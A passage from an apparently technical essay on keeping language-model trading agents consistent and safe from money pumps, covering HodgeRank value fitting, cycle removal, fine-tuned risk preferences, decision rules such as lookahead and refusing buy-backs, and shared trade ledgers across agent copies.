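Only the first step requires the language model. An ordinary program can do the rest, so a persuasive message from a counterpart can't change the values during a negotiation.

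### Fitting one list of values

Suppose an agent would pay $5 to swap A for C, $5 to swap C for B and $2 to swap B for A. A counterpart could collect up to $12 each time the agent completes the cycle. No set of values for A, B and C fits these answers, because the three amounts would have to sum to zero. The program therefore looks for the smallest corrections that bring the sum to zero. Least-squares fitting minimises the sum of the squared corrections, which here means lowering each amount by $4.

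| Swap | Agent's answer | Correction | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | $5 | −$4 | $1 |
| C for B | $5 | −$4 | $1 |
| B for A | $2 | −$4 | −$2 |
| Whole lap | $12 | −$12 | $0 |

If A is worth $0 on the new list, C is worth $1 and B is worth $2. The agent will still pay up to $1 for each of the first two swaps, but it will give up B for A only if it receives at least $2, so a counterpart can no longer profit from taking the agent through all three swaps.

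Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed this method, now usually called HodgeRank, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to rank items such as films and web pages from incomplete ratings. If the agent has answered for every pair, a good's value is the average of what the agent would pay to get it in exchange for each good on the list, counting zero for the good itself. For B, that is $5 from C, −$2 from A and $0 from B, an average of $1. The same calculation gives $0 for C and −$1 for A. These are the values above, shifted down by a dollar.

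If some pairs are missing, the program solves a set of linear equations instead. An auditor who checks only groups of three could then overlook an inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six goods in which every group of three is consistent but a cycle through all six is not. The least-squares fit exposes this inconsistency too, because it corrects cycles of every length.

One badly mistaken answer can distort a least-squares fit. Suppose an agent estimates the difference in value between each pair of four goods, and its six answers are consistent except for one, which is $12 too high. The fitted difference for that pair will be $6 too high, and four other differences will be off by $3. Minimising the sum of the corrections' absolute sizes, rather than their squares, corrects the mistaken answer by the full $12 and leaves the other five unchanged. Jiang and colleagues describe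 this variant as more robust, though it takes more computation. It doesn't help with only three goods, because there is no way to tell from the answers which one is wrong.

### When to ask the principal

A program can always find a best-fitting list, even when the answers hardly support one. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the leftover corrections as a "certificate of reliability", dividing the sum of the squared corrections by the sum of the squared answers. In the example this is 48 divided by 54, or 89%, so although the list protects the agent from the money pump, it preserves very little of what the agent said, and the resulting values are close to guesswork.

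A similar calculation picks out the doubtful pairs. The program divides a third of the cycle sum by the fitted difference between two goods, and a result above 1 or below −1 means the inconsistency is larger than the difference. When Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, only the pair *Witness* and *October Sky* failed this test, with results of 3.6 and 4.1 in two cycles. Different ways of processing the ratings also put those two films in different orders. In the $12 example, a third of the cycle sum is $4 and the fitted differences are $1, $1 and $2, so all three pairs fail and the principal should decide.

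The principal's answer can reverse the earlier list. Suppose the principal confirms that A is worth $2 more than B. The program then holds that answer fixed and has to take $6 off each of the other two differences, leaving each at −$1. A is now the most valuable good, followed by C and then B.

### Setting the margin

Suppose the agent swaps X for Y only if Y's value exceeds X's by at least the price plus a margin of $3. Over a lap of three swaps that returns the agent to its starting item, the differences in value cancel out, so the agent completes the lap only if it ends up at least $9 richer. This proof applies to an idealised agent that uses the same list of values throughout. Such an agent would be safe without a margin. The margin is there because the list may contain errors and the builder may revise it.

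Revising the agent's valuations briefly exposes it to a money pump again. If B is worth $2 more than A on Monday's list and $2 less on Tuesday's, a counterpart can sell the agent B for A plus almost $2 on Monday, then sell A back for B plus almost $2 on Tuesday. The agent can prevent this by requiring a margin on each trade at least as large as the biggest change in any single value.

The misfit between the answers and the list is a reasonable starting point for the margin. If the misfit for a set of flights were $18, a $20 margin would cover it, but the agent would also turn down a flight worth $15 more than its price. The good trades it misses would mainly be between goods of similar value, where the list is least reliable anyway. Jiang and colleagues note that when inconsistencies are confined to small cycles, the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items may be trustworthy even if the order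 of the 27th, 28th and 29th is not.

### Removing cycles from a ranking

Sometimes the builder knows only which of two goods the agent prefers, not by how many dollars. The builder can then repair the preferences by dropping some until no cycle remains. This is enough to put the goods on a single scale. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that one score per option can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they contain no cycle.

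Suppose an agent ranks five goods A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, except that it prefers E to B. That exception creates three cycles: B over C over E over B, B over D over E over B, and B over C over D over E over B. Dropping the preference for E over B breaks all three, while any other repair must drop at least two preferences.

If the builder knows how strong each preference is, the program can remove every cycle by dropping the set of preferences with the smallest total strength. An agent that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 55% of the time would lose only its weak preference for C over A. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so exact methods become impractical for long lists, though a computer can handle 20 goods. The resulting ranking may differ from a least-squares ranking of the same goods. A builder should choose one method and keep to it, since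 an agent that switched between two rankings could be led to trade the same goods back and forth.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a fast approximate method to remove contradictions from language models' comparisons of written answers. With four answers to compare, cycles appeared in 5.0% of evaluations by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those by DeepSeek-V3.2. The method puts any answer that beats all the others first and any that loses to all the others last, then repeatedly picks the answer with the most wins minus losses. It discards every preference that contradicts the resulting order. This takes less than a millisecond for up to eight answers, while the comparisons take one to ten seconds.

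The cleaned judgments were somewhat more useful for training. A model trained on them scored 52.9 on a standard test of chat ability, compared with 52.0 for one trained using Elo ratings. That difference is within the margin of error, but the model trained on cleaned judgments also had the best average rank over seven measures. Liu and colleagues justify the method by assuming that cycles come mostly from random errors, which tend to appear in more cycles than correct preferences do. That assumption is doubtful for the models in which other researchers found more inconsistency than random error could explain. Also, in a simple cycle of three goods, each good has one win and one loss, so the method has no basis for choosing which preference to drop.

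*Back to Blackwell* (2026) looks for a way of choosing that does as well as possible against its strongest alternative, without forcing a ranking on cyclic preferences. If A, B and C form an evenly balanced cycle, that could mean picking one at random. This may suit a single choice, but it doesn't tell a trading agent what price to accept for swapping A for C.

### Training a chosen preference into the model

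Fitting makes the model's existing answers consistent with each other. A principal may prefer to choose the values and train the model to use them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster did this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal weights through further training.

They described a principal's attitude to risk with one number, β. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

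μ − β(μ² + σ²),

so a higher β means more aversion to risk. They trained one version of the model for a nearly risk-neutral principal, with β = 0.0001, and another for a more cautious one, with β = 0.0045. The two should disagree about, for example, a portfolio with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 40%. The formula gives them values of about 8.0 and 11.8 for the risk-neutral principal but 7.3 and 4.2 for the cautious one.

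For each pair of portfolios in the training data, the formula set a target for how strongly the model should favour one answer, and training moved the model's odds towards it. Extra terms in the training objective penalised the model for favouring a label, for changing its odds when a useless third option was added, and for preferences that did not add up across three portfolios.

On pairs the model had not seen in training, Buchanan and Foster recovered β values of 0.000087 and 0.004560. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their standard errors both fall just outside. The misses are still small, and the original model's β was 0.0091. The table gives the scores on their six diagnostics, where 1 is perfect.

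| Diagnostic | Before training | Trained to β = 0.0001 | Trained to β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Training almost eliminated the model's bias towards one label, which reflexivity measures. But the cautious version became more sensitive to a useless third option and slightly less transitive, with cycles in five of the 120 scored groups of three. An earlier training objective had raised the cautious version's transitivity score to 0.999 but lowered its score for independence of irrelevant alternatives to 0.587.

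Five cycles are enough for a counterpart to exploit, so a builder who fine-tunes an agent should retest it for cycles and still have it trade from a stored list. The experiment covered only single-letter answers about portfolios described by two numbers, and nobody has shown that the same training would work for an agent that negotiates contracts.

### Checks at the moment of trade

When an agent gets an offer that no list covers in advance, the simplest check is to repeat the choice with the options in reverse order and keep the current goods unless both answers favour the swap. Order affects the choices of current shopping agents a good deal. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), they chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found strong position biases that changes to the shop's interface did not easily remove, so the builder has to deal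 with them inside the agent.

The check mostly catches comparisons between options of similar value. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good. Refusing to swap in such cases costs the principal little and stops a counterpart from collecting a small payment each time it reverses the list. The check doesn't prevent exploitation of a genuine preference cycle, because the agent would accept each of the three swaps in either order.

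Asking the agent to reason first is not a reliable substitute. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position bias grew in all four, and in one it changed direction. Wang and colleagues found smaller biases in models that reason before answering, perhaps because their developers had trained them to reason.

A program can also rewrite every offer in a standard format before the agent reads it. Wording alone changed some models' attitude to risk in Buchanan and Foster's tests. Llama 3.1 8B was strongly risk-averse when the options came in full sentences (β = 0.0091) and almost risk-neutral when they came in a compact layout (β = 0.0002). Gemma 4 31B barely changed. A counterpart that writes its own offers could try several wordings and use the most profitable one.

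The agent can also price its whole position by comparing everything it would hold after the trade, including cash, with everything it holds now. This check would have saved the agent that lost $17 by selling two overlapping subscriptions together and buying them back separately. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) calls this broad bracketing, as opposed to narrow bracketing, which judges only the added item. The paper identifies the preferences for which the two methods always lead to the same choices. An agent with any other preferences needs to judge the total.

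Simplifying the offers is unlikely to be enough to stop an agent from choosing a combination that is worse whatever happens. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out that in Rabin and Weizsäcker's paired gambles, the worse combination is about as complex as the better one, so complexity doesn't explain why people choose it. Sorting a portfolio into a few groups and pricing each as a whole isn't enough either. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of preferences, an agent that judges its risks in separate groups will pick such a worse combination in some choices, although larger groups make the mistake easier to avoid.

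Twenty goods can form more than a million different holdings, so nobody can price them all beforehand. For each offer, the agent has to price only two, its current holding and the one it would have after the trade. It should store both prices, because a fresh estimate later could differ enough to make the reverse trade look attractive too.

An agent that bets can repair its forecasts in a similar way. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model a question and several logically related ones, then adjusts the answers until nobody could profit from inconsistencies between them. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, this made forecasts more consistent on the checks the forecaster used, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

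Repaired forecasts may still fail the check that the program used to repair them. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. Averaging each question with its own rewording gives about 55% for the original question and 65% for the first rewording, which still disagree. Paleka and colleagues reduced such gaps by applying the repair to its own output up to four times, but each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed for a pair of questions, which limited how much they could test.

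### Losses that a consistent agent can still make

A consistent list of valuations can still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the checks for opposites and rewordings, as Paleka and colleagues point out, but would lose money to anyone who knew more. In the $12 example, the repaired list values B at $2 more than A. If the principal actually values A at $2 more than B, a counterpart can get the agent to trade A plus nearly $2 for B, and the principal loses almost $4. The repair replaces a loss of up to $12 per lap with a smaller, one-time loss, as long as the agent doesn't keep acquiring new A's to trade away.

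Bundles can cause the same kind of loss. An agent that always values two subscriptions at $60 each and the pair at $120 is consistent. If the principal values the pair at only $100, the agent will still pay $59 for a second subscription that adds $40 of value for the principal.

Fitting can also erase a preference that rightly depends on the situation. A purchasing agent may favour the fastest supplier when a machine has broken down and the cheapest for routine orders. A single list fitted to both sets of answers will undervalue speed in the emergency and overvalue it for routine orders. Chawla and colleagues warn that treating a model's preferences as a single function risks averaging over several coherent rankings, each of which might suit different users. Jiang and colleagues similarly regard large leftover corrections as part of the data rather than mere noise.

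The builder can keep a separate list of valuations for each situation, but must then control what makes the agent switch to the emergency list. If the word "urgent" in a seller's message is enough, the seller can trade with the agent under one list and reverse the trade under the other. The signal to switch should come from the principal's own records, such as a machine's fault report.

Checks also take time, and the agent can lose a deal while it runs them. Asking about every pair of goods can take thousands of questions, but the builder can ask them before trading starts. Looking up a stored value is almost instant, while asking the model again with the options in reverse order roughly doubles its response time. Where the first acceptable reply wins, a builder might check only offers above a certain price, but a counterpart that discovers this threshold can avoid the checks by keeping its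 offers below it.

Counterparts can also offer goods whose valuations nobody has checked. Ford and colleagues stress that even a test the agent passes covers only the items and prompts in it. Suppose the agent uses the repaired values of $0 for A, $1 for C and $2 for B, and a counterpart offers a new good, D. Asked directly, the agent would pay $3 to swap A for D and $3 to swap D for B. It would then accept $2 to swap B for A, so trading from A to D to B and back to A could cost it $4.

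To prevent this, the program has to give D a single value before the first trade. The agent's answer about A implies that D is worth $3, and its answer about B implies −$1. The average is $1, but the two estimates are so far apart that the agent should refuse to trade D until the principal decides what it is worth. The program should also identify goods by something like a model number, because otherwise a seller could get a new valuation of A by describing it differently.

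## Choosing a decision rule for a series of offers

Correcting an agent's valuations protects it only on goods that somebody has checked. A builder can also leave the preferences alone and change the rule the agent uses to answer a series of offers. Philosophers have studied such rules closely, but mostly for idealised agents with fixed preferences who know which offers are coming.

### Looking ahead

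An agent that judges each offer alone accepts all three swaps and goes from A and $100 to A and $97. Planning alone doesn't prevent this. Suppose the agent considers the four possible outcomes (A with $100, C with $99, B with $98, or A with $97) and rules out only the last, because A with $100 is better. It settles on B and accepts the first two swaps to get there. By the third offer, A with $100 is no longer available, and the agent prefers A with $97 to B with $98, so it pays again. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, because the agent never checks whether it will keep to its plan.

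An agent with lookahead does ask. It starts from the last offer and works back, which decision theorists call backward induction:

- At the third offer, it would swap B for A and end with A and $97.
- At the second offer, accepting therefore leads to A with $97, while refusing leaves it with C and $99. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C with $99, while refusing leaves it with A and $100. It prefers C, so it accepts.

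The agent trades once and stops at C with $99. If it can foresee that it will refuse the second swap, the first doesn't lead to the loss that further trading would cause. Dougherty describes a common view that overlooks this, on which an agent with foresight would refuse even the first swap because it can see that loss coming. By its own preferences the agent has gained, though a principal who values A above C has lost.

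This works only because a refusal ends the trading. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes an earlier pump of Rabinowicz's in which the counterpart announces three rounds and repeats any offer the agent refuses. If the agent refuses the first offer, it will accept the next two and end with B and $98. If it accepts the first offer, it will go on to end with A and $97. It prefers A and $97, so it accepts the first offer and completes the cycle even though it foresees the result.

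The agent accepts every offer no matter how many rounds are left, because accepting takes it one step further round the cycle for one more dollar, and it always prefers that trade. If the counterpart announced 99 rounds, the agent would complete 33 laps and have $1 left, the same result as for an agent with no lookahead.

### A pump that needs lookahead

A standard objection to Rabinowicz's earlier pump is that the calculation assumes the agent would still choose sensibly after making a choice that its own reasoning rules out. Refusing the first offer would be such a mistake, and an agent that had made one mistake might expect to make others. Its predictions about later rounds would then be unreliable, so the argument for accepting the first offer would fail.

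Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this. The counterpart again announces three offers, but now accepting any of them ends the trading.

```
Agent holds A and $100
|
Offer 1: pay $1 and keep A
|-- accept --> A and $99
|-- refuse
    |
    Offer 2: swap A for B, free
    |-- accept --> B and $100
    |-- refuse
        |
        Offer 3: swap A for C, free
        |-- accept --> C and $100
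        |-- refuse --> A and $100
```

The agent again works back from the last offer. At offer 3 it would take C, which it prefers to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and the agent would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between A with $99 and B with $100. The agent prefers A to B by at least a dollar, so it pays the dollar. It ends with A and $99, although it could have kept A and $100 by refusing all three offers.

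Every choice the reasoning recommends here is final, so the argument needs to assume much less, and the agent never has to trust itself after a mistake. Suppose refusing offer 1 were rational. The agent would then reach offer 2 without having made a mistake, and would still trust itself. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, the agent could count on taking C at offer 3. But it prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 can't be rational, and it would take B. Since it prefers A with $99 to B with $100, refusing offer 1 isn't rational either.

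A longer list of offers raises the price. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend their list until the agent pays just over a million dollars, provided that one cent never outweighs its preference between neighbouring goods. If an agent will pay a dollar for each step, a counterpart could announce A for $99, then B for $98, C for $97, A for $96 and so on down to C for $1. The agent would pay $99 for A at once, and the counterpart would never have to make the other 98 offers.

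An agent that judges each offer alone is safe from this pump. It refuses to pay a dollar to keep what it has, declines B because it prefers A, and takes C for free. To exploit an agent, a counterpart therefore has to know both its preference cycle and its decision rule. Giving an agent lookahead removes one weakness but introduces another.

Dougherty's pump, in which the agent owns one of each good, works whether or not the agent looks ahead. The earlier example put the three swaps on one form, but Dougherty's pump offers them one at a time. For each offer, the agent prefers the outcome where it accepts, whatever its answers to the other two, so foreseeing later offers gives it no reason to refuse. As with the form, the argument fails if refusing one offer leads the agent to refuse the rest, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that Dougherty's assumptions rule this out.

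The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a more cautious kind of lookahead called self-regulation. Where it can, the agent avoids any choice that might lead to an ending it would never pick from the full list. It would never pick A with $99 when A with $100 is on the list, so it refuses offer 1.

Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses chance. For example, the agent might hold a ticket that will turn into A, B or C with equal probability. The counterpart offers to go away for $0.50. Otherwise it will wait for the draw and then offer, for $1, to swap whatever the agent has won for a good the agent prefers to it. The agent knows that it would accept, which would leave it with the same equal chance of A, B or C and $1 less. Both outcomes it can realistically expect are worse than keeping the ticket and all its money, so self-regulation can't rule out either, and the agent pays the $0.50.

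### Sticking to a plan

All of these agents consider only what can still happen. An agent that uses resolute choice also considers what it decided earlier, and keeps to its plan even when it would choose differently without one. If it plans to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump, it keeps A and $100.

Another commercial advantage of keeping to plans is that others will sign contracts with an agent that honours them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves this for a simple two-stage game, in which the agents agree on a contract and then decide whether to perform it. If a counterpart would refuse to sign with a known cheat, a resolute agent does better by planning to comply. The result fails when the cheating is mild enough that the counterpart would still be better off than with no contract. The counterpart will then sign anyway, so the agent does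 better by planning to cheat, and the paper suggests that outside enforcement may be necessary.

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a defence of cyclic preferences. He considers an agent that has refused the first two offers, still holds A, and can now have C for free. The agent prefers C to A, so its choice to keep A needs an explanation.

An agent that planned to refuse C may do so even though it still prefers C. Gustafsson considers that irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. Alternatively, making the plan may have changed its preferences, so that it no longer wants C. But then the agent has had to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid paying, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show. The plan may also have made the agent unable to accept C. In that case, it had an extra option at the start, binding itself to the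 plan, which the original problem didn't include and which could have drawbacks serious enough to make it unattractive. Finally, the agent may value keeping to its plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that whatever reasons it had for the plan no longer apply.

These arguments depend on a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that only the options still reachable bear on whether a choice is rational. One can object that this assumes agents ignore their past, which a resolute agent doesn't do. Gustafsson defends the principle case by case, so he isn't just assuming his conclusion. But he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational, and a builder needs to know whether the principal will lose money.

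Most of his objections are weaker when applied to the builder. Someone who writes a program really can remove its ability to accept an offer, and can do so before any counterpart can charge for it. If this amounts to admitting that the preferences were defective, the builder loses nothing by admitting it. Plans are difficult in practice because the agent has to make them before it knows the offers. It can always plan to refuse everything, but then it will never trade.

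### Refusing to buy back what the agent had

A simpler rule that also uses the past is to refuse any trade that would leave the agent with the same goods it held earlier but less money than it had then. The agent needs a record of its earlier holdings, but no forecast.

The agent starts with A and $100. It pays $1 to swap A for C and another $1 to swap C for B, since it has held neither before. It refuses the third swap, which would leave it with A and $97, because it has already had A with $100. It ends with B and $98, which it likes less than its starting position because it prefers A to B and has lost $2.

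The agent would have preferred to finish the lap, since it would rather have A with $97 than B with $98. The principal may agree, because at the values in the scripted test, $30 for A and $28 for B, stopping at B costs $4, a dollar more than the full lap. The rule saves money only by preventing further laps.

The rule limits how much the agent can lose. The agent can return to a good only with at least as much money as it had there before, so it never loses money by trading in a circle. Without these circles, its trades form a path that visits each good at most once. With three goods, the agent can lose at most the price of two swaps, and with 20 goods, the price of 19.

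Combining the rule with lookahead works better in this case. The agent foresees that if it accepted the first swap, it would accept the second and refuse the third, ending up with B and $98. The first offer is therefore a choice between B with $98 and A with $100, and the agent refuses it. The table compares the rules in the two pumps.

| How the agent decides | Three swaps at $1, where a refusal ends the trading | Upfront Money Pump |
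|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone | A and $97 | C and $100 |
| Looks ahead | C and $99 | A and $99 |
| Judges each offer alone, but won't buy back | B and $98 | C and $100 |
| Looks ahead, but won't buy back | A and $100 | B and $100 |
| Sticks to a plan to refuse everything | A and $100 | A and $100 |

In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent that looks ahead but won't buy back keeps its cash, but it gives up A for B, which it likes less, because it expects that it would otherwise take C.

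Gustafsson objects that this kind of rule honours a sunk cost. When the agent is choosing between A with $97 and B with $98, it can no longer have A with $100, and he sees no reason why having once had it should matter. His objection is reasonable if the series has exactly three offers. In a market there may be a fourth, and returning to A with less money is good evidence that the same cycle of trades is about to repeat, so refusing A with $97 is a way to avoid future losses.

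The rule can also block sensible trades. If the meeting returned to Monday, the travel agent that moved a flight to Tuesday for $40 would refuse to pay $40 to move it back. The builder can allow an exception when the principal's own calendar has changed, but not on a counterpart's word alone. The rule also fails if a counterpart can start a new conversation in which the agent, or a copy of it, has no record of the earlier trades.

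### Options the agent cannot rank

An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. For example, it may be unable to rank an office near the clients against one near the staff's homes, and taking $1 off either lease wouldn't change that. If it found the two leases equally good, the discount would make it prefer the cheaper one.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that current AI agents fail to recognise such cases and would probably struggle to resolve them through deliberation even if they did. The way preference data is collected may be part of the cause. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who collect this data, including for language models, often force a choice between options that the chooser can't rank. A consistency check that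 accepts only "A" or "B" has the same flaw. An auditor can avoid it, as with GPT-4o's choice between a car and cash, by finding how far the price has to move before the answer becomes consistent.

Suppose the agent has lease X and $100, and can't rank X against lease Y even if one of them costs a dollar or two more. A counterpart offers to let it trade X for Y, and then trade Y plus $1 for X. The agent has no reason to accept or refuse either trade, so it may or may not end up with X and $99. A careful agent would decline the first trade because it could end badly and couldn't lead to anything the agent prefers to X and $100.

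Gustafsson turns that caution against the agent. His counterpart announces four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 and keep X.
2. Pay $2 and keep X.
3. Swap X for Y, free.
4. Swap X for Y and pay $1.

At offer 4, the agent can't rank X with $100 against Y with $99, so it could do either. At offer 3, waiting might therefore leave it with Y and $99, which is worse than taking Y for free, and couldn't lead to anything better, so it would take Y. At offer 2, it can't rank X with $98 against Y with $100, so it could do either. At offer 1, refusing might therefore cost it $2 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to X with $99, so it pays $1 to keep a lease it already had.

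An agent can block both of these pumps by never taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down X with $100, it won't later take X with $99. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused to pay $1 can't later pay $2, and one that has refused Y for free can't later pay for it. The agent can therefore safely refuse offer 1, and it ends up with X or Y and all its money.

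If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, the rule works even when the offers come as a surprise. The agent never holds anything worse than an option it has turned down. Suppose it refuses an offer only because it passed up something better earlier. If what it has now were worse than the offer, it would also be worse than that earlier option, and the rule has already prevented that.

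The rule fails for the agent with the A, B, C cycle because it can forbid every available option. After two swaps, the agent must choose between A with $97 and B with $98, and it likes both less than the A with $100 that it gave up. A rule based on past choices would have to override this agent's current preferences, whereas for an agent with incomplete preferences it only has to settle choices where the agent prefers neither option.

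Gustafsson isn't persuaded that a past plan should break ties either. If the agent now has no preference between two options, he thinks it can pick the one that the plan excluded without being irrational. But following the plan isn't irrational, and that is enough for a builder to design the agent to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes research in which people seem to choose in a similar way, first narrowing the options to those that no other option beats and then applying a second criterion. An agent could use its record of refused offers as the second criterion.

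### Whether a theorem forces agents to be consistent

Some writers on AI have claimed that mathematics settles the choice of decision rule. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out their argument. On this argument, a counterpart can guarantee a loss to any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent system won't be open to such losses, so advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

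No theorem proves the first step. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't cover trades or losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem rules out policies that do worse than some alternative whatever happens, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

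The connection between inconsistency and lost money therefore comes from money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions about how agents choose. Bales finds that there isn't even a proper money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or 0.1% risk. That may be a poor bargain, but the agent gets something for its penny each time.

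Philosophers disagree about whether a money-pump argument can establish completeness. Bales cites Elliott Thornley, who holds that no such argument succeeds for advanced AI, but Bales suspects that one does when the aim is to model how AI behaves. Much of the dispute depends on whether an agent would follow the rule about options it has already turned down. An agent that did could leave some pairs of options unranked indefinitely and still be safe from money pumps. It wouldn't be an expected-utility maximiser, because no utility function fits such an agent.

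Another argument is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them in. Suppose a company's agent manages 30 software accounts, 10 on contract X and 20 on contract Y. The finance and engineering departments can each veto any change. They disagree about whether X or Y is better, but both prefer X+, which is X with a discount, to X. Suppliers offer to move each X account to Y and each Y account to X+. One department vetoes the first kind of move and the other vetoes the second, so nothing changes.

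Before the offers arrive, the departments could agree to let all 10 X accounts move to Y and 10 of the 20 Y accounts move to X+. The company would still have 20 accounts on Y, but the other 10 would be on X+ instead of X, which both departments prefer. If they can't split the accounts this way, they can use a lottery to decide which moves to allow. The argument is that the agent has a reason to make another deal as long as such gains remain, and will stop only when its preferences can be described by a single utility function.

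The veto causes part of this problem. An agent that knew it could move an account from X to Y and then to X+ would make both moves without ranking X against Y, because it prefers X+ to X. Ranking X against Y also helps only if the agent knows something about which offers are likely to follow. Suppose the agent must choose X or Y now and will later be able to upgrade only one of them, with even odds on which. It will miss the upgrade half the time whether it always picks X, always picks Y or tosses a coin.

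### What an agent in an open market can know

The assumption that agents know which offers are coming suits a debate about rationality, but it is a poor basis for predicting what an AI agent will do in a market.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C. Offered A or C, it happens to take C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B and another $1 to swap B for A. It ends up with A, but with $2 less than if it had chosen A at the start. If it had known about the two swaps beforehand, it would have foreseen this loss and taken A, but in a market nobody tells it what offers are coming.

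Backward induction also needs a last offer to start from, which an open market doesn't have. A refusal doesn't end the trading, since the counterpart can repeat the offer or another seller can make it. Rabinowicz's model of repeated offers is therefore more realistic than the series of three swaps that an agent can interrupt by looking ahead. An agent built on a language model may also be bad at predicting its own answers, which can change with the wording of an offer it hasn't seen yet.

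A counterpart could exploit an agent that looks ahead by announcing offers it never intends to make. In the 99-offer version of the Upfront Money Pump, the counterpart collects its money on the first offer, so it doesn't need to own any B or C. A builder can prevent this by having the agent ignore any future offer that isn't binding. The agent then judges the present offer on its own, which protects it from the Upfront Money Pump but leaves it open to the ordinary money pump.

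Rules that rely on the agent's own records fit this setting best, because a program can enforce them without forecasting anything. If testing has found a cycle in the agent's preferences, refusing to buy back anything it has traded away limits the loss to one incomplete pass through the cycle. If the agent only has gaps in its preferences, refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down prevents the loss altogether, as long as its other preferences are transitive.

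Both rules are awkward to use when prices change. If rents rise by 5% across a city, every lease the agent once turned down now costs more, and when its own lease ends, the second rule may leave it with no lease it is allowed to sign. The builder has to let old refusals lapse when the market moves, and should use published prices or the principal's own records to confirm that it has moved. If the agent relied on a counterpart's word, the counterpart could announce a price rise, wait for the agent to clear its record, and sell it the same lease again.

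## Keeping a shared ledger of trades

An agent needs a record of what it once had to be able to refuse to buy it back. Keeping this record is hard because a company may run fifty copies of an agent at once, each in its own conversation and unaware of the others' trades. A shared ledger is a record of trades that all the copies can read and add to.

### Losses spread over several copies

Suppose a company uses one copy of an agent to sell spare printer cartridges and another to restock them. The first copy values a cartridge at $9.50 and sells it for $10, while the second values it at $12.50 and pays $12. A counterpart that buys from the first and sells to the second gains $2 a unit. After a thousand units, the company has as many cartridges as before and $2,000 less. Each copy is consistent by itself, so you would find nothing wrong if you tested them separately for preference cycles.

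The copies may value the cartridge differently because their instructions differ, or because a counterpart's opening offer influenced one of them. This could not happen if both looked up its value on one stored list, since no single value is both below $10 and above $12. The ledger helps mainly with goods that aren't on the list and with lists that change.

A counterparty can also exploit a preference cycle across copies of an agent. Suppose three copies all have the A, B, C cycle, each holds a different one of the goods, and each pays $1 to swap it for the one it prefers. The principal still owns one of each good and is $3 poorer, but no copy has bought back anything it had before. If each copy checked only its own history, it would allow the trade.

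Several counterparts can also run one money pump together. Suppose a single agent holds A, and counterparts 1, 2 and 3 hold C, B and A respectively. Each counterpart offers to swap its item for whatever the agent then holds plus $1.

| Lap | Agent swaps A for C with | Agent swaps C for B with | Agent swaps B for A with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterpart 1 | Counterpart 2 | Counterpart 3 |
| 2 | Counterpart 2 | Counterpart 3 | Counterpart 1 |
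| 3 | Counterpart 3 | Counterpart 1 | Counterpart 2 |

After three laps, everyone has the good they started with, the agent has lost $9, and each counterpart has gained $3. The counterparts don't need to know about the cycle or about each other, because the agent picks the next swap itself. A combined record of the trades contains a full circle after the first lap, but if the agent kept a separate record for each counterpart, none would contain one until the third lap.

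In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that one can treat a team whose members don't share information as a single player who forgets. They compare what such a player earns with perfect memory to what it earns without it, and prove that the ratio has no upper limit in general.

### What to record and how to search it

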